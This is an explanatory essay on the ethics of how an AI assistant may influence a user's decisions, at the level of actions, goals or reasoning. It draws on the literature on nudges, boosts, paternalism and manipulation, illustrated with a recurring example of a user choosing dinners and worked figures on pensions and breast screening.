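# Which level of a person's decision making an assistant may legitimately influence: actions, goals or reasoning

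## Three levels of a decision: action, goal and reasoning

When an AI assistant helps someone with a decision, from what to eat tonight to whether to leave a job, it also influences that decision. It can affect what the person does next, what they are trying to achieve, or how they think the matter through. Philosophers and behavioural scientists were debating such influence well before these assistants existed, though they mostly considered governments, doctors and advertisers. Researchers who study recommender systems (the software that picks the next song or video for a user) now face the same problem. All these groups are divided over whether it matters morally which part of a decision an influence targets.

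An influence on a person's decision is legitimate if it does not wrong them, whether or not it benefits them. A doctor who passes off a sugar pill as a drug may leave the patient feeling better. But the deception still distorts the patient's practical reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, and that gives the patient grounds for complaint even if the pill works. Honest advice that turns out badly does harm but wrongs nobody.

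### Nadia's dinners

Nadia asks an assistant to order her weekday dinners. She wants to save money and enjoy her food. Every afternoon the assistant sends her a short list of dishes and she picks one, usually the noodles, which cost £14. A lentil curry further down the list costs £6 and is better for her.

The assistant could move the curry to the top. People tend to choose what catches their eye, so Nadia will probably order it more often. This is action-level influence, which changes what a person does next without changing their goals or how they reason.

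The assistant could instead try to make Nadia care more about her health. It might mention her heart now and then, or send her a story about someone who changed their diet at forty and felt better. If this works, good health will matter more to her in June than it did in May. Influence on what a person wants or values is goal-level influence.

Or it could teach her to judge a month of dinners together instead of one at a time. The noodles cost £8 more than the curry, which is easy to dismiss on one evening but adds up to £160 over twenty weekday dinners. Reasoning-level influence affects how a person weighs evidence, compares options or makes plans. It can succeed even if Nadia's orders stay the same, because she may look at the £160 and decide that good noodles are worth it.

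A level is the part of a decision that an influence targets. Researchers who study real conversations with assistants use a different three-part scheme.

A goal can be final or instrumental. A person wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. The same goal can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, which calls final goals "intrinsic" desires, gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Nadia wants to enjoy her dinner for its own sake, but she wants to save money for another goal, say a deposit on a flat.

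An assistant could lead a person who wants to save money to care about her health in two ways. If it persuades her that bad food leads to expensive dentistry, it gives her a reason to eat well that depends on her wish to save, and she would lose that reason if dentists were free. If it brings her to value health in itself, it changes one of the basic goals that her other wants depend on. Most of the dispute about goal-level influence concerns this second kind of change.

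### Where information fits

Information does not get a level of its own, even though assistants spend much of their time providing it, because of how decisions are put together. A choice between two sweets may rest only on liking one of them better, but a choice of what to study at university depends on what the person believes each course will lead to, how they value those results, and how they combine the beliefs with the values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes complex choices this way, and its description is close to the three levels, with beliefs as an extra ingredient.

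A simple calculation shows how the parts differ. Suppose an enjoyable dinner is worth £20 to Nadia. The noodles cost £14 and she is sure to enjoy them, so they score 20 − 14 = 6. The curry costs £6 and she thinks she has a 50% chance of enjoying it, so it scores 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4, and she orders the noodles. If the assistant truthfully tells her that the curry kitchen has a new cook, and she raises her estimate to 70%, the curry scores 0.7 × 20 − 6 = 8 and she orders it instead. The assistant has changed only her belief about the curry, leaving her values and her way of comparing dishes as they were.

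Goal-level influence would change the values that go into the sum. If Nadia came to value a dinner being healthy at £3, the curry would score 7 at the old odds and win. Reasoning-level influence would change the sum itself, for example by counting the properties that a month of dinners has and a single evening lacks: the tenth plate of noodles in a row is duller than the first, and £160 pays for a weekend away. Just adding up twenty evenings would not change the result, since twenty sixes still beat twenty fours. Moving the curry up the list changes none of the numbers, and works because Nadia, like most people, does not do the sum every time.

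A new belief can change a person's actions, goals or reasoning. News of the cook changed an action, and the warning about dentists gave Nadia an instrumental goal. If she learned that she spends more when she orders hungry, she might start planning the week on Sunday, which would change how she reasons. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes models in which a preference changes because a belief has changed from models in which the person's basic evaluations change. Information changes preferences in the first way.

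The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the worry that even purely informational influence might manipulate people through the choice of which facts to present. For example, nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste. Similarly, an assistant that printed calories beside every dish, but never the customers' ratings, could change Nadia's choices even if every figure were accurate.

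### What an influence targets and what it reaches

An influence often affects more than its target. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), who compare ways of using behavioural science in public policy, distinguish an intervention's immediate target, which may be a person's behaviour or their competence, from the causal pathway by which it works. For instance, a clearer layout of medical statistics changes the reader's surroundings, but its target is the reader's ability to understand risk.

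Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) write in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that commercial recommender systems target behaviour, trying to get users to click, buy or stay longer. But behaviour and preferences affect each other, so a system that changes what people do can also change what they like, and then use those new preferences to learn what to recommend next. The paper calls for research. Its causal diagram draws on psychological studies of habit and choice, but it does not measure how much any assistant changes its users.

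Still, it is easy to imagine this happening to Nadia. After a month with the curry at the top of the list, she may have come to like lentils, and after three she may think of herself as somebody who eats well. An influence aimed at her actions would then have changed her goals. Influencing goals can also change actions, and this is usually intended, since few people would try to make Nadia care about her health without expecting it to change what she eats.

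The target of a piece of software is whatever its makers built or trained it to change directly, even if the change serves a further purpose. An assistant that teaches Nadia to think in months because she will then probably order cheaper food still targets her reasoning. A rule against influencing goals could therefore forbid an assistant only from targeting them, or it could forbid any influence that foreseeably reaches them. The broader rule would prohibit much that looks harmless, perhaps including the order of items on a menu.

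### Autonomy and the terms around it

Most objections to influence appeal to autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own motives and judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that philosophers commonly set two kinds of conditions for autonomy. Competency conditions require that a person be able to think rationally and control themselves. Authenticity conditions require that the desires that move a person really be theirs, and often that the person could reflect on those desires and endorse them.

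Authenticity and competence do not map neatly onto the three levels. On such a mapping, interference with goals would threaten authenticity, interference with reasoning would threaten competence, and influence on an action alone would threaten neither. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, draw a similar line between whose ends a person acts on and how the person decides. They report critics who think that ordinary action-level influence is wrong in both respects, because the resulting choice is no longer the person's own and comes about through a weakness in their thinking.

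Those critics are concerned with the nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose without removing any option or greatly changing the money or effort it takes. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term famous in 2008. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts apples at eye level, and moving the curry up Nadia's list is the same kind of nudge. Sunstein has since extended the term to reminders, warnings and satellite navigation, while Schmidt and Engelen exclude simply providing information, partly because it does not raise the ethical worries that made nudges controversial. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing levels.

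A boost is an intervention that builds a person's competence to make their own choices. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) give the example of dieters who learn to arrange their own surroundings so that tempting food is out of reach, instead of leaving this to a cafeteria manager. The lesson in judging dinners by the month is a boost if it leaves Nadia better able to choose by her own standards. An assistant that taught her to accept its top suggestion without reading the rest would also change how she reasons, but it would weaken her competence to choose for herself.

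The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a strict definition of paternalism as interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and solely for their own good. Writers on nudging use the word more loosely, for steering people for their own good even where nobody interferes with their liberty, and they distinguish two kinds. Means paternalism steers people towards goals they already have, as when the assistant promotes the curry because it is cheap and Nadia wants to save. Ends paternalism steers them towards goals they do not have. If the assistant promoted the curry purely for the sake of Nadia's health, about which she had said nothing, that would be ends paternalism even though it targeted only her actions. The division between means and ends therefore does not match the division between actions, goals and reasoning.

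Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. Roughly, it is influence by means that are unfair to the person's judgement, such as deception or exploiting a weakness. Philosophers disagree over whether its essence is bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and some doubt that it has a single essence. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", a description that would cover manipulation at any of the three levels. The assistant could manipulate Nadia's action by telling her falsely that the noodles had sold out, her goals by shaming her about her weight until she cared about little else, or her reasoning by undermining her confidence in her own judgement until she left every choice to the assistant.

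### Does the level matter?

Suppose the assistant can influence Nadia's goals or her actions, and the two kinds of influence are otherwise alike: equally visible to her, equally easy to undo, equally low in stakes and subject to the same consent. If changing her goals would still need a justification that reordering her menu would not, then the level matters in itself.

The level at which an assistant influences a decision might matter only as a warning sign. Changes to a person's goals may tend to last longer, be harder to notice, and seldom be what the person asked for. A careful designer would then be wary of influencing goals, but only where those reasons applied. The level might not matter even as a warning sign, in which case a rule about levels would forbid some innocent influences and allow some bad ones.

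Influencing a person's goals does not always have higher stakes than influencing their actions. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who exploits this influences a single action, but the patient may die from the operation. Getting Nadia to like coriander changes what she wants, but hardly matters to anyone. These cases leave open whether influencing goals usually has higher stakes, and whether it is still objectionable when the stakes are low.

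There are five competing views on which level an assistant may influence. The first, familiar from public policy, is that an assistant may steer Nadia's actions towards goals she already has but may not influence the goals themselves. Supporters of boosts would prefer it to improve her reasoning and leave the choice to her. A more permissive view is that it may also help her change her goals, as a good friend or teacher might. Others hold that legitimacy depends on the method rather than the level, so an assistant may argue honestly that she should care about her health but may not lie about the price of a dish. The fifth view is that influence at any level is legitimate if Nadia has authorised it. This view relies heavily on her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences and how they may change. Some published schemes arrange meta-preferences in layers above a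 person's ordinary likes and dislikes.

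## The view that an assistant may steer actions but not goals

Sunstein compares means paternalism to a satellite navigation device. A driver tells it where she wants to go and it proposes a route, which she can ignore, though she may then get lost. Ends paternalism would be a device that steered "people toward a destination that is not their own", as Chicago Policy Review's *Do the Ends of Nudge Policy Justify the Means?* quotes him. For an assistant, the comparison suggests that the user should choose the goal and the assistant may nudge her actions toward it.

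### The case for steering

Thaler and Sunstein start from the fact that people make predictable mistakes, such as forgetting, putting things off and expecting too much of their own willpower. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his pills but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text reminders, and he takes the pills and is very glad of the messages. The doctor uses knowledge of Luke's forgetfulness to help him do what he already wanted to do.

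A menu also has to list its dishes in some order, and those at the top will sell better whether or not anyone planned it. Sunstein argues in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudging is therefore unavoidable, because every website has a design. If the order will influence Nadia anyway, it might as well help her. But this shows only that the assistant has to use some order. It could list the dishes alphabetically or shuffle them every day, and then nobody would be steering her. *On the ethics of public nudging* (Schubert, 2015) counts only deliberate attempts to alter behaviour as nudges. Deliberately putting the curry first has to be justified by the good it does her.

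Thaler and Sunstein call their paternalism "libertarian" because opting out stays easy. If the assistant has misjudged Nadia, she scrolls down to the noodles and loses a few seconds.

Thaler and Sunstein say that a successful nudge should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein readily accepts that nudging is paternalistic, and the phrase is meant to limit what the paternalist may do. A cafeteria manager who believes that everybody should eat lentils may not use that belief to judge whether the new layout works.

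### How a default changes a choice

A default is what a person gets by doing nothing. Much of the evidence on defaults comes from the 401(k), an American workplace pension account into which employees pay part of their wages. Employees traditionally had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the company signs them up at a set rate, usually between 3% and 6% of pay, and they can change the rate or opt out. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) report in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* that participation among fairly new employees rose from 37% to 86% when one large company switched to automatic enrolment.

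According to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, defaults work through three channels, the simplest of which is effort, since staying put is easier than switching. In a 2001 survey at a large company, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did so. Another employer first required staff to state a savings rate by a deadline, and later let them sign up whenever they liked. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under the deadline, and the later system took two and a half years to reach the same level. Many of those employees apparently wanted to save but kept putting it off.

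A default also looks like advice. A new employee who is enrolled in a retirement plan at 3% may reasonably assume someone at the company thinks 3% is sensible. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, which reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, concludes that defaults work partly because they reveal what policymakers think.

Finally, the default sets the point from which people measure gains and losses. Before an employee enrols in a pension plan, saving means giving up some pay. Once the company has enrolled her, leaving the plan means giving up the pension. People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so the same plan looks better to her once she is enrolled.

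Means paternalism describes some effects of a default better than others. Sunstein gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks that joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to it. Automatic enrolment removes an obstacle between Edna and a goal she already has. A default can also imply advice, which helps her only if the advice is good. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes an employer that added money only to contributions above 12%, which probably made 12% a poor rate to choose. The employees who stayed at that rate earned about a third less than their savings rate would suggest. A default can also set a new reference point, which changes how much Edna would mind losing her pension and so comes close to changing what she values.

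### Smokers who want to smoke

Edna is an easy case because everyone, Edna included, agrees about what she wants. *Paternalisms and Nudges* (Scoccia 2018) considers nudges against smoking and overeating, which Thaler and Sunstein also defend as means paternalism. Libertarian critics reply that these habits are often perfectly rational, so a nudge against them imposes an end that the person rejects. Scoccia finds it hard to say whether the habits are rational, but agrees with the critics that Thaler and Sunstein fail to take people's true preferences seriously. Only a "prudential" paternalism, roughly one that appeals to what is good for people whatever they want, could justify the nudges. Given what many smokers and overeaters want, that will often be ends paternalism.

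Sunstein's defence relies on cases like that of Ted, a smoker who cannot quit and wishes he had never started. Gruesome pictures on the packet upset Ted so much that he stops, and he is glad. Sunstein thinks such people are common. In a small survey he ran, 70% of about 200 respondents agreed that they had some issue with self-control.

Scoccia finds the neglect of people's own preferences especially clear in Sunstein's answer to the objection that nudges threaten autonomy. In one of his discussions of autonomy, a 2014 passage that Schubert quotes, Sunstein argues that institutions constantly make choices for us and that we are "both better off and more autonomous as a result", because nobody has the attention to decide everything. This is a fair point about pension forms, but it hardly applies to a smoker who has thought about smoking and wants to carry on.

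Suppose Ted's neighbour is that smoker. He knows the risks and would rather have the cigarettes than the extra years. The same pictures are on his packet, and if they make him quit, they have moved him towards a longer life when he preferred to keep smoking. He was free to ignore them, so the influence was gentle, but the goal still wasn't his. A health ministry can't print different packets for Ted and his neighbour. An assistant that talks to each of them could ask what he wants, and Scoccia's objection is less damaging to an assistant that does so.

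### Finding out what a person wants

The economist Robert Sugden thinks a navigation device is a bad example of paternalism because the driver chooses the destination. In a reply to Sunstein, he writes that the word loses any useful meaning if it covers all the expertise people choose to hire, including the road atlas and the car mechanic. Whether or not it counts as paternalism, an assistant is justified in acting on a clearly stated goal, but Nadia has stated two goals.

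She wants to save money and to enjoy her food, and the curry is better for the first goal but worse for the second. On the earlier figures, the noodles score 20 − 14 = 6 and the curry scores 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4. An assistant that puts the curry first to save her money therefore leaves her £2 a night worse off by her own reckoning. The curry scores higher only if her chance of enjoying it, p, is above 60%, because 20p − 6 must be greater than 6.

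An assistant could also make the curry win by counting each pound Nadia spends as w pounds, where a higher w means more concern for saving. The noodles then score 20 − 14w and the curry 10 − 6w, so the curry wins when w is above 1.25. At w = 1.5, the curry scores 1 and the noodles −1. An assistant that used 1.5 could truthfully say it was serving Nadia's wish to save. But it would have replaced her weighting of the two goals with its own, and how a person weighs her goals is as much a part of her ends as the goals themselves.

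Nadia may never have settled on a value for w, just as Edna may want to save without any view on how much. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that raised its default savings rate from 3% to 6% of pay. Among employees with 15 to 24 months' service, 28% saved 3% and 24% saved 6% under the lower default. Under the higher default, 4% saved 3% and 49% saved 6%. For many employees, the default supplied the figure rather than just helping them reach one they already had in mind.

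Sunstein accepts that his standard gives no single answer when a person's judgement depends on how the options are presented. In his example, Thomas is unsure about an operation. He will have it if his doctor stresses what he stands to lose without it, and decline if the doctor stresses what he stands to lose by having it. He will be equally content either way. Sunstein argues that the standard still rules out anything Thomas would regret, but that the doctor has to consider Thomas's welfare directly to choose between the two outcomes. Sugden doubts that Thomas would stay content. Shortly before surgery, he might read a medical website that stresses what he stands to lose by having the operation, and wish he had refused. The doctor cannot use Thomas's judgement to decide how to present the options if that judgement depends on the presentation.

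One response is to go by what people would want if they made no mistakes, rather than by what they say. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein shift between this reading of "as judged by themselves" and a narrower one, on which people already accept the judgement they fail to act on. The narrower reading fits Thaler's dinner guests, who thanked him for taking away a bowl of cashew nuts before the meal, but not a man who has eaten fatty food for years and believes his diet is sensible. To say that this man wants a nudge, Thaler and Sunstein need the broader reading, and then what he is said to want depends mostly on the planner's idea of a mistake. Sugden points out that they identify no particular error of reasoning behind obesity, but infer that there must be one from the fact that people are overweight.

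Sugden's example is Jane, who is overweight, knows what dieticians advise and usually picks the cake. She might say that she resolves to resist it but can't. She might also say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that her thin grandparents died young anyway, or that expert advice keeps changing. Only the first answer admits a failure of self-control, and Sugden guesses, without data, that it would not be especially common. Sunstein's survey is some evidence against him, though it counted any issue of self-control, however small. It also began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which Sugden calls a classic nudge.

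The assistant cannot justify a nudge by working out Nadia's goals from her orders alone. She usually orders the noodles, and she needs a nudge only if those orders are mistakes. In that case they are poor evidence of what she wants, and the assistant must look elsewhere. Schubert suggests that behavioural algorithms may one day identify some of people's preferences better than people can themselves, but Nadia may have no settled preference to identify. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* objects that Thaler and Sunstein's standard assumes a settled preference, while behavioural economics has found that people construct their preferences when they face a choice.

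Pension records are just as hard to interpret. In employees' first year, automatic enrolment at four companies seemed to raise saving by 2.2% of pay. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, put the long-run gain at only 0.6%, because employees left to themselves gradually caught up, some people changed jobs too soon to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42% of their balances. If a worker stays enrolled for two years and then withdraws everything, an assistant that saw only the transactions could not tell whether she wants to save for retirement. She may have emptied the account out of the same impatience that once stopped her signing up. Or she may have needed the money between jobs, in which case, as Beshears and colleagues accept, the withdrawal may be particularly valuable to her.

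### Instrumental goals

Suppose the assistant convinces Nadia that cooking on Sundays would save her more money than any choice of takeaway. She now wants to learn to cook, so the assistant has influenced her goals. But she wants this only to help her save for the deposit on her flat, so a means paternalist would count it as a means. Means paternalism therefore permits more than the slogan "actions but not goals" suggests. It forbids changing a person's final goals or their relative importance to that person.

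As with the warning about dentists, the test is whether she would drop the new goal if it stopped serving the old one. That is harder to tell when she wants something both for itself and for what it brings. The test also allows some very large changes. An assistant might persuade a student who wants to help sick people to become a nurse instead of a doctor, which could alter forty years of her life without changing a final goal. Yet the rule would forbid the much smaller change of getting Nadia to like coriander for its own sake. Sunstein himself calls the distinction between means and ends "important but troubled" in *Behavioral economics and paternalism*.

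### What the view allows for Nadia

The assistant may move the curry to the top of the list if the curry serves her stated goals taken together, which it does only after the news of the new cook. The assistant may not make the same change purely to benefit her heart. The permission also does not cover other effects the change may have, such as giving her a taste for lentils after three months.

On this view, if a user wants to save money but does not value health for itself, the assistant may not try to make her value it, however much good that might do her. This rules out telling her stories about people who changed their diets at forty. The assistant may tell her that bad food leads to expensive dentistry, if that is true, because this appeals to her wish to save. If she later says that she would like to be healthier, health becomes one of her goals, and the assistant may steer her towards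 it.

The slogan doesn't cover teaching Nadia to judge dinners by the month, but means paternalism allows it, because seeing the £160 total helps her pursue both of her goals. If she looks at the total and keeps ordering noodles, the lesson has not failed. The assistant would overstep if it compared the £160 only to a weekend away and never to twenty good dinners, since that would favour one of her goals over the other. Critics who object that nudges bypass reasoning would prefer the lesson to the reordered list. A means paternalist would use whichever got Nadia more of what she wants.

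## The view that an assistant should improve reasoning instead of steering choices

If the assistant puts the curry at the top of the list, Nadia may get the dinner she would have picked after some thought, but without thinking the choice through. Some philosophers object to this even when the dinner is the right one. Supporters of boosts would rather teach her to choose better herself.

### The bypassing objection

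In 2010, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that a nudge can reduce people's autonomy while leaving their freedom almost intact. By autonomy they mean the extent to which people "have control over their own evaluations and deliberation" (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan, for example, gives her staff a new option to judge for themselves. But if she designs the plan to make use of weaknesses in how they decide, their saving reflects her tactics as well as their own judgement.

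Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes the message "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. They think this message, if it works, may threaten liberty more than a seat-belt law does. A driver knows about the law and decides to obey it, whereas the viewers lose some control over how they decide. Gingerich (2015) quotes their claim that attempts to undermine this control are, on the face of it, "as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

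They make an exception for influence that nobody can avoid, such as the effect of the order of dishes on a menu. But they hold that a deliberate push still imposes one person's will on another, even if the effect would have been just as strong by chance. They see no threat in a cooling-off period, or in a form that requires an answer, because neither pushes people towards a particular option. An assistant could similarly ask Nadia to set a weekly budget before it shows her any food.

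Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, complained in The New York Review of Books in 2014 that nudging leaves people no better at choosing. The nudger puts a better dish first on the menu instead of teaching him not to order the first thing listed. Waldron thinks this offends dignity, by which he means a person's sense of her own worth as a chooser. He admits that a single nudge, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, looks harmless, but he worries about a "nudge-world" in which somebody has arranged almost every decision he makes. A person who consults an assistant all day about food, money and work is closer to living in that world than an employee who is automatically enrolled in a pension.

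In *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, the philosopher Joseph Heath calls Waldron's position "Enlightenment 1.0" and wants people to abandon it. In his book *Enlightenment 2.0*, Heath argues that people reason well only with a lot of help from their surroundings. Supporters of boosts can agree with much of that, since some of their methods also change people's surroundings.

### What makes a boost different

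Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare two ways to get employees to save more. One is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that Thaler helped to design, in which employees agree now to put more into their pension each time they get a pay rise. They sign up because people give up future money more easily than money they could spend today, and they stay in out of inertia. The scheme relies on both weaknesses without correcting them.

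A savings boost would teach employees something they could use elsewhere, such as a simple rule for dividing their money equally among the available funds. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff base the idea partly on a trial in which owners of very small businesses learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers, with an IOU for anything they moved between them. Their bookkeeping and even their revenues improved, and this training helped significantly more than a standard accounting course. The savings boost is hypothetical, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff leave open whether it would raise saving as much as the nudge.

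Supporters of this view think people can learn. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist whose research produced many of the early boosts, argues in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) that Thaler and Sunstein's case for nudging wrongly makes education look hopeless.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also say that if people go back to their old behaviour when an intervention stops, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. For example, a computer tutorial taught people to turn probabilities into counts of cases, and they did just as well 15 weeks later. A leaflet that did the conversion for them would be only a short-term boost, because it would help only with the figures printed in it.

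Persistence alone is a weak test of whether the assistant has improved Nadia's reasoning. She might keep ordering curry after the assistant stops putting it first simply because she has got used to lentils. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that a repeated nudge can leave lasting routines, and say that such a nudge has become a boost. But a routine can last because of a new taste rather than a new skill. A better test is whether Nadia can now do something she could not do before, such as working out the monthly cost of a habit the assistant never mentioned.

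The ethical case for boosts depends mostly on the learner's cooperation. People can't learn a method without paying attention to it, so the teacher has to be open about the aim and the learner can refuse. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff infer that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do. This inference is weaker for an assistant because it can teach by repetition. If it ended every conversation about food with a monthly total, Nadia might start thinking in monthly totals without having agreed to be taught.

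### Breast screening for 200 women

In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) asks what happens when a boost works and people use it to make choices that shorten some of their lives. His example is Mike Pearson's infographic about breast screening. It uses natural frequencies, which are plain counts of people and are easier to reason with than probabilities.

| Out of 200 women | With screening | Without screening |
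|---|---|---|
| Have treatment for breast cancer and survive | 12 | 8 |
| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |
| Have a harmless cancer and never find out | 0 | 3 |

Of 200 women, 15 have breast cancer whether or not they are screened. Screening prevents one death, but it also puts three women through treatment for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Of the 12 treated survivors in the screened group, 8 would have survived with treatment even without screening, 3 needed no treatment, and 1 survived because of screening. A leaflet could truthfully say that screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by a quarter, from four to three, but a reader might easily think it saves more than one woman in 200.

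Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the infographic, though its own leaflet states in words that screening saves one life and leads to three needless treatments for every 200 women screened, or about 1,300 lives and 4,000 needless treatments a year. Bovens wonders whether officials feared that the picture would put women off. If it put off one woman in ten, and those women had average risk, about 130 more women would die each year and 400 fewer would have needless treatment. Bovens insists that officials must tell the truth, but suggests that they might "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

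Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) answered Bovens in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, after their *Moving from nudging to boosting* had prompted his article. They point out that the infographic omits the women whom screening wrongly flags (false positives) and the psychological and health harms to them. They also think it unwise to let doctors with vested interests, or officials who ignore differences in what women want, make the trade-off for them.

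Adding the false positives would make screening look less attractive, so it would not ease Bovens's worry. The point about who makes the trade-off is more persuasive. On the infographic's figures, screening is worthwhile for a woman who considers avoiding death from breast cancer more than three times as important as avoiding needless treatment. Many women surely think so, and Bovens offers no data showing that the picture reduces attendance. If some women understand the figures and stay away, an official who makes the figures less clear to get them back is no longer helping them pursue their own goals.

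### Nudges that work through reasoning

Levy (2017) argues in *Nudges in a post-truth world* that some nudges work through a person's reasoning, contrary to what the bypassing objection assumes. People often dismiss good evidence from a source they distrust. In the United States, corrections to myths about President Obama's health reform worked on both his supporters and his opponents when they came from Republicans, who had no wish to defend the reform. Choosing a Republican to deliver the correction is what Levy calls a "nudge to reason", because it makes people more responsive to the evidence.

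Levy argues that checking a source's record and motives is part of reasoning well, because people have to rely on others for most of what they know. This is his reply to the possible objection that evidence has the same weight whoever delivers it. For example, people have a reason to believe politicians who admit something that hurts their own side. He counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it reliably helps people deliberate better, whether or not they are aware of it. An instinct that produces constant false alarms would not qualify, even if it occasionally led someone to the truth.

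By this standard, some ordinary nudges also work through reasoning. An employee who keeps a default savings rate because she takes it as expert advice is reasoning, unlike one who never opens the form. Similarly, Nadia may order the top dish because she trusts the assistant to know what suits her, or because she taps whatever comes first. The objection that nudges bypass reasoning applies fully only in the second case.

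Keeling (2017) objects in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics* that an influence can work through people's reasoning and still fail to respect their autonomy. In his example, two facts bear on a choice between A and B. Knowing just one gives a person overriding reason to choose A, but knowing both gives decisive reason to choose B. Someone who wants you to choose A can tell you only one fact and let your own reasoning lead you to A. Keeling also imagines a law that makes a newspaper print arguments for the politics it opposes, to make its readers more open to other evidence. He thinks the law fails to treat readers as people who chose their newspaper for good reasons.

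In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) agrees that such nudges can threaten autonomy but replies that ordinary argument can too. He says that deceiving or coercing people is disrespectful whatever mental process one uses to do it. He sees nothing disrespectful in the newspaper law if the government is open about it, because readers can skip the articles.

This is a good defence of nudges to reason, but it also means that engaging someone's reasoning is not enough to make an influence legitimate. If the assistant told Nadia about the curry kitchen's new cook and left out the complaints since he arrived, it would deceive her even though she drew a sensible conclusion from what she heard.

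### Whether better reasoning favours some goals

Boosts seem fair to people with different goals, since a saver and a gourmet can both use arithmetic. But teaching someone to reason better requires a view of what good reasoning is. Hausman makes a similar point about nudges in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, noting that calling a choice flawed requires "some standard of correctness". Turning a probability into a count of cases has a right answer that doesn't depend on what anybody wants, but other methods are less neutral.

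The rule of maximising expected value is to multiply each possible result of an option by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose Nadia wants to invest her savings for a year. An account pays £400 for certain. A fund has a 60% chance of gaining £2,000 and a 40% chance of losing £1,500, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 1,500 = £600. If the assistant trains her to maximise expected value in pounds, she will choose the fund.

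Nadia may hate losing money, though. If each pound lost matters to her twice as much as each pound gained, the fund scores 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 3,000 = 0 and the account scores higher. A careful assistant would ask about this before doing the sum, rather than treat her caution as a mistake. But even that assistant takes a side in a dispute about rationality. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes just because they are the worst, which the standard theory does not allow. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff often prefer simple rules of thumb, which can do better than elaborate calculation when people know little about the risks.

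Teaching someone to give more weight to the distant future comes even closer to changing her goals. In one exercise that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff count as a boost, people met a digitally aged version of themselves and became more likely to choose money later over money now. In another exercise, people wrote about how they wanted future generations to remember them, which strengthened their intentions to protect the environment.

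An exercise like this could change Nadia's dinners. Suppose a pound of her deposit will be worth £2 of today's enjoyment to her when she buys the flat in five years, and she discounts each year of waiting by 10%. The pound is then worth 2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ £1.18 to her today. On the earlier figures, with a 50% chance of enjoying the curry, the noodles score 20 − 14 × 1.18 ≈ 3.5 and the curry scores 10 − 6 × 1.18 ≈ 2.9, so she chooses the noodles. If meeting her older self halves her discount to 5%, the pound is worth 2 × 0.95⁵ ≈ £1.55. The noodles now score about −1.7 and the curry about 0.7, so she switches to the curry, although she has learned nothing new about either dish.

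Whether Nadia now reasons better depends on what was wrong with her reasoning before. Some people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, yet would gladly wait the extra day if both dates were a year away. They will keep changing their minds as the dates approach, and may well want help with that. Somebody who steadily cares a little less about each later year does not have this problem. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that people can decide for themselves when to use the skill of connecting with their future selves. That is a fair answer if Nadia knows what the exercise tends to do and asks for it because she wants to save more. But if the assistant presented the exercise simply as a lesson in clear thinking, it would be hiding an influence on what she values.

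### Why a company might withhold a boost

In *Nudge versus Boost*, Hertwig and Ryall (2019) ask whether someone with the power to nudge would ever give it up. In their economic model, a policymaker repeatedly deals with the same biased person. Each time, it can leave her alone, nudge her or boost her. The boost is free and permanently removes her bias. From then on, she chooses what is best by her own standards, and nudges no longer work on her.

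Suppose the policymaker is a company that gains 1 on each day Nadia orders what it wants and loses 1 on each day she doesn't. On nine days out of ten, they want the same dinner. The company earns an average of 1 a day by nudging her every day, but after a boost it would earn only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. So it never boosts her, even though the boost costs nothing and they nearly always agree. Hertwig and Ryall prove more generally that if nudges work in every situation, and the two sides disagree in some situations but not in others, the policymaker never boosts. It gives up good results for the person now because it may want to nudge her against her wishes later.

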